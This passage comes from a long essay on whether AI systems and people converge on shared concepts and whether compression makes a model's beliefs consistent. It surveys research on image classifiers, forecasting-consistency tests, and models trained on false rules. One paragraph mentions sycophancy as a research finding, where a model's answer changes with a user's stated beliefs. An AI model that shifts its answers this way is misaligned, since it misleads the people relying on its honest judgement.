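Compression is the most widespread of these pressures. Computation uses energy, so any physical system can do only a limited amount of it, and shorter descriptions save work. Suppose a learner records 100 yes-or-no features for each of 1,000 apples. A separate list for each apple would take 100,000 bits. If 90 of the features are the same for every apple, the learner can store those once, under "apple", and record only the other 10 for each one. That takes 90 + 1,000 × 10 = 10,090 bits.

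According to the post, an atom-by-atom description of an apple contains about 10^25 quantities. If we treat the apple as an object, a handful of quantities, such as position and momentum, are often enough to predict where it will go. Arithmetic saves effort in a different way, because someone who knows that 3 + 2 = 5 doesn't need to learn it separately for sheep and coins.

How many concepts learners share then depends on how much of their environment they share. In the post's example, aliens arrive on Earth. Because they live under the same physics, they should already have arithmetic, geometry and some notion of objects. If they are also about our size and live at our pace, they should have concepts like ours for liquids, containers and tools. They would need to study Earth, or learn from human data, to acquire the concepts of chairs, money and promises. So we could expect to argue with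 them about arithmetic when they arrived, but they would have to learn what a promise is before we could argue about whether somebody had broken one.

Wentworth attributes shared concepts to the world. The post accepts that learners converge but doesn't take this as proof that the concepts come from the world rather than from similarities among the learners. Both views predict that ten similar networks trained on internet photographs will all learn to recognise apples. To decide between the views, researchers would need learners that differ much more.

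### When an apple becomes a toaster

The post's main example comes from a paper by Fort and colleagues on image classifiers, which are networks that assign labels to pictures. Standard classifiers mostly agree with people about ordinary photographs. But someone can make barely noticeable changes to the pixels of a photograph of an apple until the classifier confidently labels it a toaster. A similar gap appears even without any attempt to deceive the classifier. If an optimiser searches for the picture that the classifier rates as most apple-like, the result does not match the human concept of an apple.

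Fort and colleagues trained classifiers on several copies of each picture at different resolutions and required them to give the same answer for every copy. According to the post, the resulting categories match human ones far better. An attacker can still change the answer, but the changes needed now make sense to people. For example, turning a cloud into a mountain adds a dark outline and uses the cloud's white pixels as snow, while turning an elephant into a dinosaur colours it green and gives it spikes.

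The post concludes that human-like concepts of mountains and elephants are convergent for learners trained on internet images, provided the architecture handles different scales consistently. Architecture may not explain all of the difference, since Fort and colleagues also changed the inputs and the training objective. Whatever the cause, the two kinds of classifier had different concepts even though both could label ordinary pictures.

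This kind of difference is easy to miss. Suppose a person's concept of a toaster and a network's concept differ on one photograph in a billion. A test on a million random photographs would have about a 99.9% chance of showing perfect agreement, but someone searching for a disagreement might find one quickly.

The person who calls the altered picture an apple and the network that labels it a toaster may have different concepts of a toaster, a difference that ordinary cases never revealed. If so, their beliefs about the picture seem contradictory but may conflict no more than those of the two people talking about different kinds of bat.

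Chalmers's test for verbal disputes could sometimes show whether a disagreement is only about words. If two language models give different answers about whether a picture shows an apple, a researcher could avoid the word "apple" and ask whether the object grew on a tree, or whether it could brown a slice of bread. If the models' answers to all such questions match, the disagreement is probably about the label. The test doesn't work on a simple image classifier, because it can only output labels.

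Texture may be a milder example. *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* discusses a finding that some image networks rely more on texture, and less on shape, than people do. Such a network might label every living cat as we do but label a cat-shaped teapot with a brick pattern differently. The survey points out that human vision evolved on moving scenes rather than snapshots, and a commenter adds that these networks' design favours repeating patterns. If so, the difference comes from the learners' data and architecture, as the convergent view predicts.

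### How alike learners have to be

Some readers doubted that the convergent version is a separate view. One commenter argued that the pressures that matter, to predict well and to save time and memory, are close to universal, and that the hypothesis would be too weak to be worth having if learners had to share more pressures than these. Another, in the discussion under *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, compared convergence on abstractions to the evolution of wings. Different animals converged on wings because physics limits how anything can fly, so the commenter saw the convergence and the physics as parts of the same phenomenon.

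The comparison with wings gives good reason to think that convergence has something to do with the world. But physics doesn't determine which animals will fly. The two kinds of classifier are also evidence against relying on universal pressures alone, because both had to predict labels with limited resources and still ended up with different concepts. A defender could answer that image classifiers are too narrow to count.

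Another dispute was about what it means for a group to be natural. Suppose a learner groups colours by how close they are. If it measures their amounts of red, green and blue light, a very dark red and a very dark blue are close, because both have little of all three. If it uses hue as one of its measurements, they are far apart. A natural grouping therefore seems to require a natural way of measuring things, and the convergent version doesn't need one.

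A defender replied that information theory avoids this problem. In his example, each dot on a graph comes from one of two sources, and someone then stretches and bends the graph until no clusters are visible. The shortest description still assigns each dot to one of two sources, so a learner could in principle recover the categories. The critic wasn't persuaded that this establishes a privileged grouping in general. Wentworth and Lorell's conditions still hold under any reversible recoding of X₁ or X₂ separately, because they depend only on probabilities. But they also depend on how a learner divides its observations into X₁ and X₂, so the critic's worry applies to that division.

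*Abstractions are not Natural* goes further and attributes convergence almost entirely to similarities between the learners. A system with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept of blue. Someone who has never met a computer won't have the concept of a laptop, and no amount of teaching would give a tarantula the concept of Bulgaria. Defenders of the hypothesis usually don't count such cases against it, because the learners had different sensors, surroundings or brains.

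The post uses a game to argue that goals matter too. Two agents play on a six-by-six board of black or white squares. Each can see the whole board and flip one square at a time. The first scores points for black squares in the top half and white squares in the bottom half. If its program has to be short, it will probably use the categories "top half" and "bottom half" instead of a separate rule for each square. The second scores points for white squares around the rim and black squares in the middle, so it will probably use "rim" and "middle". Soto had already raised the role of goals with Wentworth, using pressure as an example, in *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent* (2024).

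These agents have different concepts but don't have to disagree about any fact. If the first agent counts 11 black squares in the top half and the second counts 9 white squares on the rim, both counts can be right.

The post argues that the hypothesis becomes trivial if the learners must have similar sensors, surroundings, constraints and goals. In the extreme case, the hypothesis is only that identical systems have identical concepts. A defender replied that only the environment has to be mostly the same. Learners with different sensors can still converge, though they need more ability first. People, for example, learned to use the concept of radio waves without being able to see them. Different goals and constraints shouldn't matter either, provided they reward general-purpose ability and the learner achieves it. The defender added that a failure to converge in such cases would be one of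 the clearest ways to refute the hypothesis.

The reasoning behind this reply is that a learner can predict accurately with little computation only if it uses natural abstractions. Simulating every particle would also work, but it would take an enormous amount of computation. Less capable learners may use different subsets of the available abstractions, so the useful version would describe those learners. The most capable learners would need nearly all the abstractions. Another commenter applied this to the board game. If both agents play on one board, each has to predict what the other will flip, so the first agent now has a reason to learn "rim" and "middle".

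This makes the claim easier to test in principle but postpones the test. A difference in learners' concepts doesn't count against the hypothesis until the learners are capable enough, and nobody has specified how capable that is.

### Human data and the shape of physics

In *An Ontology of Representations*, Margot Stakenborg accepts that current AI systems converge but attributes this mainly to their training data. People choose what to photograph and write about, and they design cameras to record the light that human eyes can see. Models trained on these photos and texts may be converging on how the world looks to people, at human scale.

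A defender might answer that more varied data would solve this, since a model could learn from satellite images, medical scans and protein structures as well as holiday photographs. Stakenborg replies that people also designed the instruments that produce this data and decided where to point them. She also doubts that more data would lead to a unified set of concepts, because physics itself may be a patchwork of theories that work at different scales.

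Her examples differ in how well they support her argument. Galileo's law says that falling bodies accelerate at a constant rate, while Newton's theory makes the acceleration about 0.03% smaller a kilometre above the ground. The theories conflict, but both use the concept of acceleration, so this looks like a small difference in belief. Mass is a better example. Newtonian mass is conserved and adds up when objects are combined, whereas the relativistic concept sometimes given the same name behaves differently. The two concepts nearly match at everyday speeds but diverge at very high ones, rather as the human and machine concepts of a toaster do under optimisation.

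She also challenges Wentworth's favourite case, the box of gas. In classical physics, the entropy of a gas depends on how finely a physicist divides up its possible microscopic states, and nothing in nature fixes that division. For a simple gas, though, a finer division only adds a constant to the entropy. This leaves the temperature unchanged, because temperature depends on how entropy changes with energy. The more serious version of her objection is that someone still has to choose which large-scale quantities to track.

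*Reality and Practice* supports part of her explanation. In the mathematics behind the Platonic representation hypothesis, networks converge on how often things occur together in their data. If that is what models share, they could also share mistakes. Two models trained on the same popular misconception may agree about it completely, and their agreement would not be evidence that it is true.

A commenter on Stakenborg's essay reported experiments that don't clearly support either side. He trained a network to learn which things tend to occur near each other in time. When it could memorise the collection of texts, it reached 97% accuracy in training, but nothing it learned transferred to new material. When the collection was too large to memorise, its accuracy was only about 43%, but it formed concepts that worked on novels it hadn't seen. This suggests that convergence depends on how much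 pressure a learner is under to compress its data.

Shuffling the order of events removed 95% of the signal, so the network had learned something about sequence and not just which words were common. The commenter also found that the method worked on both gene activity and text, which is hard to explain by shared human data alone. The comment doesn't give enough detail for a reader to check these claims.

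### Electrons, effort and marriage

Convergence may also depend on what the concepts are about. In a comment under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky said that he wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI system. He expects an AI's concepts to match ours best when they serve only to predict the natural world. He expects a worse match for concepts about possible actions, and the worst for reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on how the mind using them works.

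Yudkowsky's example is "easy to understand". A machine might have nothing like human effort, and so no concept of easiness. It might sort problems by which of seven kinds of method work on them. Yudkowsky allows that "easy to understand" might be general enough to have a counterpart. Martin Randall pointed out in the same discussion that this is much milder than Yudkowsky's 2022 statement that an AI system's thoughts are alien "on a staggering scale".

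If he is right, arguments about electrons will usually be real disagreements, but some arguments about easiness will not. Suppose Jill calls a proof easy and a machine classes it as hard. They don't contradict each other if each is describing how hard the proof is for itself. They could still disagree about whether *Jill* will find the proof easy, and a machine that predicts people well would need some concept of what Jill finds easy. One commenter suggested that all such concepts could be restated as facts about the speaker.

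The same idea applies to taste. A discussion of *People who want different things might make different abstractions* considers whether people with different preferences would ever form the same high-level concepts. One reply was that people who like different dishes still share the concept of food and can agree that each prefers what tastes good to them.

It isn't always clear which concepts are reflective. Someone in the discussion with Yudkowsky listed "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" as concepts that aren't, and Randall objected to "marriage". After a Catholic annulment and a legal divorce, a priest might say that the couple had never been married, while Randall would say that they had. If the two agree about every ceremony and document, their dispute resembles the one about going round the squirrel.

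### Whether "good" is a convergent concept

Yudkowsky counts human values among the heavily reflective concepts. Lucius Bushnaq replied that an AI system would still need to represent them to predict what people do, because treating people as if they pursue goals is an efficient way to make those predictions. But he saw little reason to expect the system's own values to resemble the ones it represents.

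In a comment on *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth gave at least an 85% chance that the things humans care about are natural abstractions, but said he was less certain about human values themselves, mainly because they differ so much between cultures. In his answer about whales, however, he didn't count disagreement as evidence against a shared concept. The two positions are consistent if "human values" means a particular set of priorities, since two cultures can share the concept of liberty and still rank it differently.

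Commenters on *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* disagreed about what evolution implies for moral concepts. One argued that "good" is convergent among humans because we evolved as social primates in large groups, and that intelligent insects living in colonies might not share it. Another argued that a creature with different moral instincts might still understand our moral concepts, since people have concepts of both selfishness and altruism without being wholly selfish or wholly altruistic.

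The post leaves the question open but explains why the answer matters for AI. Some people believe that Claude Opus 3, a language model from Anthropic, learned a general concept of good. If that concept is natural in the strong sense, it should remain close to ours in unfamiliar situations. If it converges only under particular conditions, the model might agree with people in nearly every ordinary case but diverge from them under strong optimisation, as the classifier did with the apple.

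In *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?*, the AI safety researcher davidad argues that language models grasped a natural abstraction of good somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. He thinks the most efficient way for a model to become capable is to learn nearly all human concepts and find more coherent versions of them. The other speaker thinks neither people nor models have discovered such an abstraction. He says that human morals fail badly outside familiar situations, and that models give contradictory answers about what to do when the same question is worded differently.

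Contradictory answers don't by themselves refute davidad's claim, since a learner can have a concept and still make mistakes with it. He compares the models to a calculus student who understands differentiation but gets an exam question wrong. That student makes different mistakes from one who doesn't understand differentiation, and improves more with practice. This suggests testing his claim by looking at the pattern of a model's moral mistakes and how they change with training. His own evidence is much less formal. He regained confidence in the idea over the past year by talking to language models about it, which he acknowledges should make some people very suspicious.

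## Whether compression makes one learner's beliefs consistent

A calculus student who understands differentiation but gets an exam question wrong has the right concept and a mistaken belief. Premise 1 of the original argument is that better prediction requires better compression. A self-contradictory description of the world is usually longer than a consistent one, so the premise gives a reason to expect a learner to lose such mistakes as it improves, at least when they conflict with its other beliefs.

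### One list or 4,950 answers

Suppose a learner has to say which of any two mountains is higher, from a group of 100. If it stores a separate answer for each of the 4,950 pairs, it needs 4,950 bits, and it could answer that A is higher than B, B is higher than C and C is higher than A. It could instead store one list of the mountains in order of height. There are 100! possible orders, so the list takes log₂(100!) bits, or about 525. If the learner takes every answer from the list, its answers can't contradict each other. To give an answer that conflicts with the list, it would have to store an exception, and specifying one pair out of 4,950 takes about 12 more bits.

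The saving grows with the number of cases. For 1,000 mountains, the list is nearly 60 times shorter than the separate answers.

Predicting text is also a form of compression. A learner that assigns the next word probability p can encode it in log₂(1/p) bits, so a word given a 50% chance takes 1 bit and a word given a 1% chance takes 6.6. Training that rewards short codes should therefore favour learners that replace thousands of separate answers with one rule, which should remove many contradictions.

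This is a good argument when all the answers come from one list.

### Text by many authors

Now suppose the learner has to reproduce two guidebooks that rank the 100 mountains differently. It needs two lists, or about 1,050 bits, and some way to tell which book it is reading. That is still much shorter than 9,900 separate answers. If the two orders are unrelated, the books contradict each other on about half of the pairs, and the compressed version keeps all of these contradictions. The learner could remove them by dropping one list, but then it could no longer reproduce that book.

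Both lists use the same concepts, since they are about the same mountains and the same relation of being higher.

Language models learn from many authors who disagree. An astronomer and a believer in a flat Earth both write about the Earth, the horizon and ships sailing away. If the style of a page shows which of them wrote it, a model that keeps track of the author can predict "round" or "flat" with near certainty. A model that gave "flat" a 1% chance on every page, because the Earth isn't flat, would need 6.6 bits to encode the word each time the flat-Earth believer used it. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, similarly describes the best compression of a contradictory corpus as a mixture of sources.

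Such a model has to be consistent about what each author writes. "The astronomer writes that the Earth is round" and "the other author writes that it is flat" can both be true. The model's predictions for text obey the axioms of probability because the network's last step makes the probabilities of all possible next words add up to 100%. But the same model could continue "The chance of rain tomorrow is" with "70%" and "The chance of a dry day tomorrow is" with "50%". Each is a reasonable prediction of what somebody might write, though no one person should believe both.

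Developers later train their models to answer as a single assistant, but this may not merge the authors into one. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for training models to be self-consistent, points out that the usual methods train each response independently, so responses can conflict. One of its examples is sycophancy, in which a model's answer changes with the beliefs a user has expressed, even if they are irrelevant to the task. The problem becomes clear only when someone compares several conversations.

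### False rules that compress well

If a model can store a second guidebook in little extra space, it should also be able to store a false theory that way, provided the theory follows a rule. Krestnikov tested this by training small language models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The wrong solutions contained random errors in one version of the experiment and followed one false rule for each type of problem in the other.

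Krestnikov shows that checking whether a model gives the correct solution a higher probability than a wrong one is a biased test of whether it prefers correct solutions. If half the solutions are correct and the rest are spread evenly over ten different errors, a model that merely copies these frequencies gives the correct solution 50% and each error 5%. The correct solution is then more probable than any single error, though the model has no preference for it. Krestnikov instead compared the probability of the correct solution with the combined probability of all the wrong solutions the error-generating program could have produced. By this measure, a model that copies frequencies gives the correct solution exactly 50%.

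A model with 86 million parameters chose the correct solution over one with random errors 59.0% of the time. When the errors were systematic, it chose the correct solution 48.8% of the time, or 49.3% when Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length. So the model partly filtered out the random errors but didn't filter out the false rules behind the systematic ones at all. Models with 3.08 billion parameters showed a similar contrast, with 56.6% for random errors and 49.3% for systematic ones.

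Krestnikov also trained models on Wikipedia paragraphs, half of which had systematic substitutions, such as Japan for France and Tokyo for Paris. These models preferred the true version of a paragraph in only 46–49% of pairs. Frequency mattered much more than truth. In the mathematical experiments, when 80% of the solutions followed the false rule, the model preferred the false solution in 90% of pairs.

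The one exception was a false rule that changed only the first multiplication in a problem and left the rest of the working correct. The truth had some advantage over this rule, but Krestnikov has no explanation for why.

These results fit the idea that compression removes disorder and not falsehood, but they don't establish that compression is the cause. Krestnikov claimed that it was in an earlier version of the paper and withdrew the claim in the current one. If compression were the cause, the correct solution's share should rise when the false rules take longer to describe. Krestnikov tested false rules that needed a table of 1 to 64 constants, and the correct solution's share fell from 55.6% to 51.3% as the table grew.

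The predictability of the errors did make a difference. When one visible digit in the problem determined the error, a model with 474 million parameters gave the correct solution a probability of only 43.4%, compared with 54.9% when the errors were unpredictable. The correct solution was still more probable than the error the digit selected, and the saved results don't show whether the model had moved towards the false system or had only become less confident in the true one.

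A model that gives about 50% to each of two incompatible solutions isn't contradicting itself, because it may be accurately predicting that half of the solutions it sees will be wrong. But it hasn't formed the single consistent picture of arithmetic that the compression argument led us to expect. The paper makes no claims about commercial models, which are far larger than Krestnikov's.

### Lewis's map of Princeton

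People also hold conflicting bodies of belief, even when they have no other authors to imitate. The philosopher David Lewis gives himself as an example in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982). He once believed that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant within 20 degrees. The first two beliefs put the street and the railway at least 50 degrees apart, so the three beliefs can't all be true.

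Lewis had every concept he needed to notice that his beliefs were inconsistent. He explained that they were divided into overlapping fragments that he used in different situations. One fragment contained the direction of the street, another contained the direction of the railway, and both contained the belief that the two were parallel. Each fragment was consistent, and he never reasoned from both at once. When he put them together, he concluded that the street and the railway both ran northeast–southwest.

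A compressor would seem to have a reason to merge the fragments, since one map is shorter than two that overlap. But it first has to find the conflict, and that can be difficult. Any two of Lewis's three beliefs are consistent with each other, so checking them in pairs would have missed the contradiction. A learner with a million beliefs has about 1.7 × 10^17 sets of three. Checking them all at a billion sets per second would take more than five years, and would still miss contradictions that only arise among four or more beliefs.

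For this reason, a sensible learner might leave some contradictions alone. Johnston (2022), in *Contradictions and the structure of reasoning*, argues that inconsistency can arise in a well-functioning system, because it is generally better to draw on inconsistent beliefs than to force the whole system to be consistent. *Fragmentation and the Preface Paradox* keeps a requirement of consistency but rejects the picture of a person's beliefs as one unified body. (In the paradox, an author believes every statement in her book and also believes, as she admits in the preface, that at least one of them must be wrong.)

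Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, build a decision theory that represents one mind by several sets of probabilities, each of which applies in a different kind of choice. The theory requires only local coherence, and more of the obvious logical consequences of a person's beliefs become available to her as her attention shifts. Such a theory would explain how someone can use information for one purpose and fail to use it for another, which Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, treats as the main evidence for fragmentation. Egan also says that philosophers have yet to work out how to build such models in detail and how to judge whether a fragmented believer is rational.

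In *Against fragmentation*, Norby objects that the word "fragment" doesn't refer to anything psychological in the contexts where philosophers usually use it. If he is right, saying that Lewis had two fragments only repeats that he reasoned differently on different occasions. Likewise, when a language model gives conflicting answers in two conversations, attributing them to two fragments explains nothing until somebody identifies the fragments independently of those answers. One candidate is the authors the model has learned to imitate, since a researcher can change the apparent author and see whether the answer changes.

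### Limited time to think

The probability axioms are too demanding for any learner with limited time, because they require a probability of 1 for every logical truth. The trillionth digit of π has only one possible value, so a perfectly coherent reasoner would give the right digit a probability of 1 even if it had never done the calculation. A reasoner that hasn't had time to calculate the digit would do better to give each of the ten possibilities about 10%, although this violates the axioms.

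*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) proposes a standard for reasoners in this position, and calls those that meet it logical inductors. The standard treats each probability as a price. A share in a statement pays a dollar if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, so a reasoner that gives the statement a probability of 50% will buy or sell the share for 50 cents. The reasoner changes its prices over time as it proves more statements. Very roughly, it meets the standard if no reasonably fast trading strategy with limited risk can make unlimited profits from it.

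If a logical inductor prices a statement and its negation at 60 cents each, a trader can sell it one share of each for $1.20 and pay out only a dollar. A trader who could keep finding such errors forever would make unlimited profits, which the standard for logical induction forbids, so the inductor must eventually stop making any kind of error that a fast strategy can exploit. But the standard allows limited profits, so the trader could still make 20 cents today, or on a thousand different days.

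*Logical Induction* (2016) shows that a logical inductor's beliefs are coherent in the limit. For instance, if one statement implies another, the first can't end up with a higher probability than the second. This guarantee is weak on its own because, as *Inductive Coherence* (2016) points out, a reasoner could meet it and still give a theorem any probability until proving it. Logical inductors do better because they learn to recognise patterns before they can prove each instance, as with the late digits of π, but they can still hold contradictory beliefs at any finite stage.

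Nobody has shown that training a neural network produces a logical inductor, so a trained network isn't guaranteed to have consistent beliefs even in the limit. The theory of logical induction shows that contradictions in a learner's beliefs aren't a sign of missing or badly formed concepts, since an ideal reasoner with all the concepts of arithmetic would also have contradictions.

### Betting against a forecaster

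Researchers measure self-contradiction in a language model by asking it several related questions and comparing the answers. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) did this with questions about future events. They took questions from prediction markets and news articles and had a language model write related ones, such as the opposite of a question or a combination of two. They asked the forecasting model each question separately so that it couldn't adjust one answer to fit another.

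Ten checks then compared the probabilities. In one, the chance that an event will happen and the chance that it won't must add up to 100%. In another, the chance of P multiplied by the chance of Q given P must equal the chance of both P and Q.

The main score is the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecaster, much as in logical induction. A forecaster failed a check if its answers were at least as exploitable as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed between 18% and 66% of the time, depending on the check and the source of the questions. It failed more than half the time even when the check compared its answers to two paraphrases of the same question.

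More consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate. On the prediction-market questions, violations of the rule for conditional probabilities correlated at 0.92 with the forecasters' average error. But the correlation depended heavily on which consistency rule was tested. For the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1, it was 0.60 on the market questions and −0.36 on the news questions.

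Paleka and colleagues also tried to remove the contradictions by building a forecaster that generates and answers related questions, then adjusts its answers as a trader would. It became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but didn't reliably improve on other checks or become more accurate. A forecaster can pass several of the checks by answering 50% to every question. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) has a similar example for questions with three possible answers. A system that gives each answer a probability of 1/3 and its negation 2/3 passes every test in that paper but provides no information about the question.

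Unadjusted forecasts are still inconsistent. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) gives the example of a forecaster that assigns a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%, which is impossible because every win by at least 5% is also a win by at least 1%. According to the paper, this kind of inconsistency is the norm for forecasters based on language models, because they answer each question independently and have no mechanism for reconciling the answers.

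### Newspapers, cats and paraphrases

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven recent models on questions that require them to infer something hidden. In one, several newspapers have reported on whether a textile factory will close. The model sees how often some of them have been right before. In separate conversations, it estimates the chance that the factory will close, the chance that one newspaper, the Gazette, is careful, and the chance of closure if the Gazette is careful and if it is careless. The correct answers fit together like this:

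0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

A model can get all of these wrong and still be coherent if its numbers fit together in the same way. For OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the direct answer differed from the answer implied by the other three by an average of only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points, respectively.

Potash also asked some questions in three wordings to find out whether a model was inconsistent or merely unsteady. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average discrepancy, equivalent to about 6.5 percentage points for probabilities near 50%. Most of GLM's discrepancy varied with the wording, so averaging several answers would reduce it, but a large part of Gemini's persisted across wordings. Potash detected persistent discrepancies in four of the seven models, though those in GPT-6.1 Sol were small.

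Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, wrote 350 logic questions with definite answers and four logically related versions of each. One question asks whether cats are mammals, and a related version asks, "Is it NOT the case that it is NOT true that cats are mammals?" GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly, but it answered both the original and all four related versions correctly for only 60.3% of the questions. If its errors had been independent and equally frequent on every version, that figure would have been about 95%.

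Rewording a question can also make a model's answers inconsistent. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on paraphrased questions about facts and mathematics. Average accuracy usually changed by no more than about five percentage points, but many individual results changed. In the worst cases, as many as 47% of the sets of paraphrases produced conflicting results. The real number of contradictions may be higher, because for factual questions Faghih and colleagues recorded only whether each answer was correct, incorrect or missing, so two different wrong answers counted as agreement.

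### Whether larger models contradict themselves less

Some of the best evidence comes from comparing smaller and larger models by the same developer. Two other tests also provide evidence. *OptimismBench* (2026) includes a test of whether a model's estimates move in the right direction as a cause gets stronger or weaker. In *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026) examined the next-word probabilities of models that had not yet been trained as assistants. For example, if a model accepts "dog" as a completion of "A Golden Retriever is a", it should also accept "mammal".

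| Test | Smaller model | Larger model | With size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potash: average discrepancy in log-odds | Claude Haiku 5.5: 0.37 | Claude Opus 5.5: 0.12 | More consistent |
| Gu and Chen: all five versions right | GPT-5.4-mini: 60.3% | GPT-5.4: 86.6% | More consistent |
| *OptimismBench*: estimates that move the wrong way | Claude Haiku 4.5: 29.3% | Claude Opus 4.6: 29.2% | No change |
| Richardson and colleagues: implications satisfied better than chance | Gemma-3 270M: 79.7% | Gemma-3 12B: 45.2% | Less consistent |

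In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) asked models to compare points on a line and to reason about family trees. Smaller models also did worse on these tasks. All of them were highly inconsistent, and even the stronger DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini weren't fully consistent.

The Gemma result may reflect what people write more than what the models believe, so it may be weaker evidence in the other direction than it looks. People probably write that a golden retriever is a dog more often than that it's a mammal, so a model that predicts text better could give "mammal" a lower probability without believing any less that a golden retriever is one. Richardson and colleagues adjusted the probabilities for the number of plausible next words, and the pattern remained. They warn that it doesn't show that larger models reason worse.

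More reasoning doesn't reliably help. In Gu and Chen's tests, a higher reasoning setting raised GPT-5.4-mini from 60.3% to 85.4% but left GPT-5.4 at 86.6%. GPT-5.4 got much better at nested negations but much worse at questions involving "all" and "some", because it often answered that the truth couldn't be determined. In Potash's tests, the two most coherent models did the least reasoning. When a model reasoned longer about one wording of a question than another, its answers were no more coherent.

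Contradictions tend to become rarer as models improve, but unevenly, and it isn't clear that compression is responsible. Larger and newer models may also have been trained differently. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) lists several studies in which researchers made language models more coherent by training them for it. Two models from one developer could therefore differ in consistency for reasons unrelated to how well they compress text.

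### A missing concept or a conflicting belief

In principle, a missing concept should look different from inconsistent beliefs, because it can make a learner wrong in the same way every time without making it contradict itself. The doctor who had never heard of blood sugar thought the cholesterol test was useless, and she would have said so however anyone worded the question.

Most of the tests don't cleanly separate inconsistent beliefs from other errors. Gu and Chen count any wrong answer as an inconsistency, so a model that answered "Cannot be determined" to all five versions of a question would fail despite giving the same answer each time. A model can also misread a double negation without holding conflicting beliefs about the subject. GPT-5.4-mini scored 98.7% when the new version only put the question in the passive voice, but 72.4% when it reversed an "if … then" statement and negated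 both halves. This suggests that the model had more trouble with the logic of the question than with its subject.

Faghih and colleagues suggest that if a model answers at least one paraphrase of a question correctly, it has the knowledge but can't always retrieve it. That may often be true, but some correct answers could be luck. If a model has narrowed the answer down to five possibilities and effectively picks one at random for each wording, it has a 67% chance of being right at least once across five wordings. A very weak model can also look consistent. In the same tests, a Qwen3 model with only 0.6 billion parameters answered essentially none of the questions in one factual set correctly, so there were almost no right answers that rewording could turn wrong.

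One of Potash's questions comes closer to separating the two. It describes 300 batteries from an older and a newer production line. Technicians charged some slowly and some quickly, and the model has to estimate how many would have kept their capacity if all of them had been charged slowly. It can't just use the results from the slowly charged batteries, because most of those came from the older line, whose batteries lasted better under slow charging.

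DeepSeek V4-Pro gave the right share for each line and the right chance of success on each, which together imply an overall rate of 60.5%. But when Potash asked for the overall rate directly, it answered 67.35%, which is the success rate among the batteries that technicians had actually charged slowly. It did not make this mistake when asked about fast charging. DeepSeek could evidently tell the two kinds of question apart, so a missing concept does not explain its answer well. But this was a single answer, so it may have been a slip rather than a settled belief.

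## Networks with similar representations and different answers

The tests in the previous section compared one model's answers with each other. To find out whether separate learners converge, researchers compare two models. They can measure representational similarity, which is how alike the models' internal activity is on the same inputs, or predictive agreement, which is how often the models give the same answer. If shared concepts led to shared beliefs, the two scores should rise together.

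### How researchers measure similarity and agreement

When a network processes a photograph, each layer produces a list of numbers, one for each artificial neuron. This list is the layer's representation of the photograph. Researchers compare two networks' representations by looking at how each network relates the inputs to one another. They can't compare the lists number by number, because the networks may have different numbers of neurons, and neuron 7 in one has no particular connection to neuron 7 in the other.

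One common measure uses nearest neighbours. For each photograph, a researcher finds the k other photographs with the most similar representations in each network, then calculates the share of these neighbours that the two networks have in common. The score is the average share across all photographs. If k is 10 and there are 1,024 photographs, two unrelated networks would score about 0.01 (10/1,023) by chance.

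Another measure, centred kernel alignment or CKA, uses all the distances between inputs and not just the shortest ones. Put one network's representations in a table R, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron, and subtract each column's average. Do the same for the other network to get R′. Then

CKA = ‖R′ᵀR‖² / (‖RᵀR‖ × ‖R′ᵀR′‖),

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. It is 1 if one network's representations are a rotated, shifted or rescaled copy of the other's.

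These measures can give very different results. Suppose each network has a single neuron, so that it places photographs along a line. Network A puts two sharks at 0 and 1, two cars at 10 and 11, and two tulips at 20 and 21. Network B has the same layout but swaps the sharks with the cars. Every photograph has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, so the neighbour score with k = 1 is a perfect 1. But the cars are closer to the tulips in network A and the sharks are closer in network B, so the CKA between the networks is only 0.25.

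Predictive agreement is simpler, but it depends on accuracy. Two networks that are each right on 90% of inputs must agree on at least 80% of them, because their errors together cover at most 20%. High agreement between accurate networks is therefore unsurprising.

Representational similarity doesn't directly measure shared concepts. Suppose two networks each have one neuron for shape and one for colour, but the colour neuron's values are 100 times as large in one network. Colour then almost entirely determines the distances between inputs in that network, which can lower its CKA with the other, even though shape can be read off both. A high score can also mislead, since two networks that respond only to the snow in photographs of huskies will look very similar, though neither has the concept of a husky. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes the related objection that convergence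 between models doesn't establish what their representations are about.

Networks with similar representations also don't necessarily give the same answers. Suppose two networks place sea animals on the same line, from 0 for a typical fish to 1 for a typical mammal, with whales at 0.5. One labels everything above 0.4 a mammal, and the other everything above 0.6. Every similarity measure gives their representations a perfect score, but the first network labels whales as mammals and the second does not.

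Agreement is an imperfect measure of shared belief because an answer doesn't show how confident the network was. A network that gives "cat" 51% and "dog" 49% disagrees with one that gives "cat" 49% and "dog" 51%, but agrees with one that gives "cat" 99%. Researchers can partly correct for this by comparing all the probabilities. Two systems can also give identical answers with no recognisable similarity between their internal representations, as Wentworth's example of a system that encrypts its inputs showed.

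### The Platonic representation hypothesis

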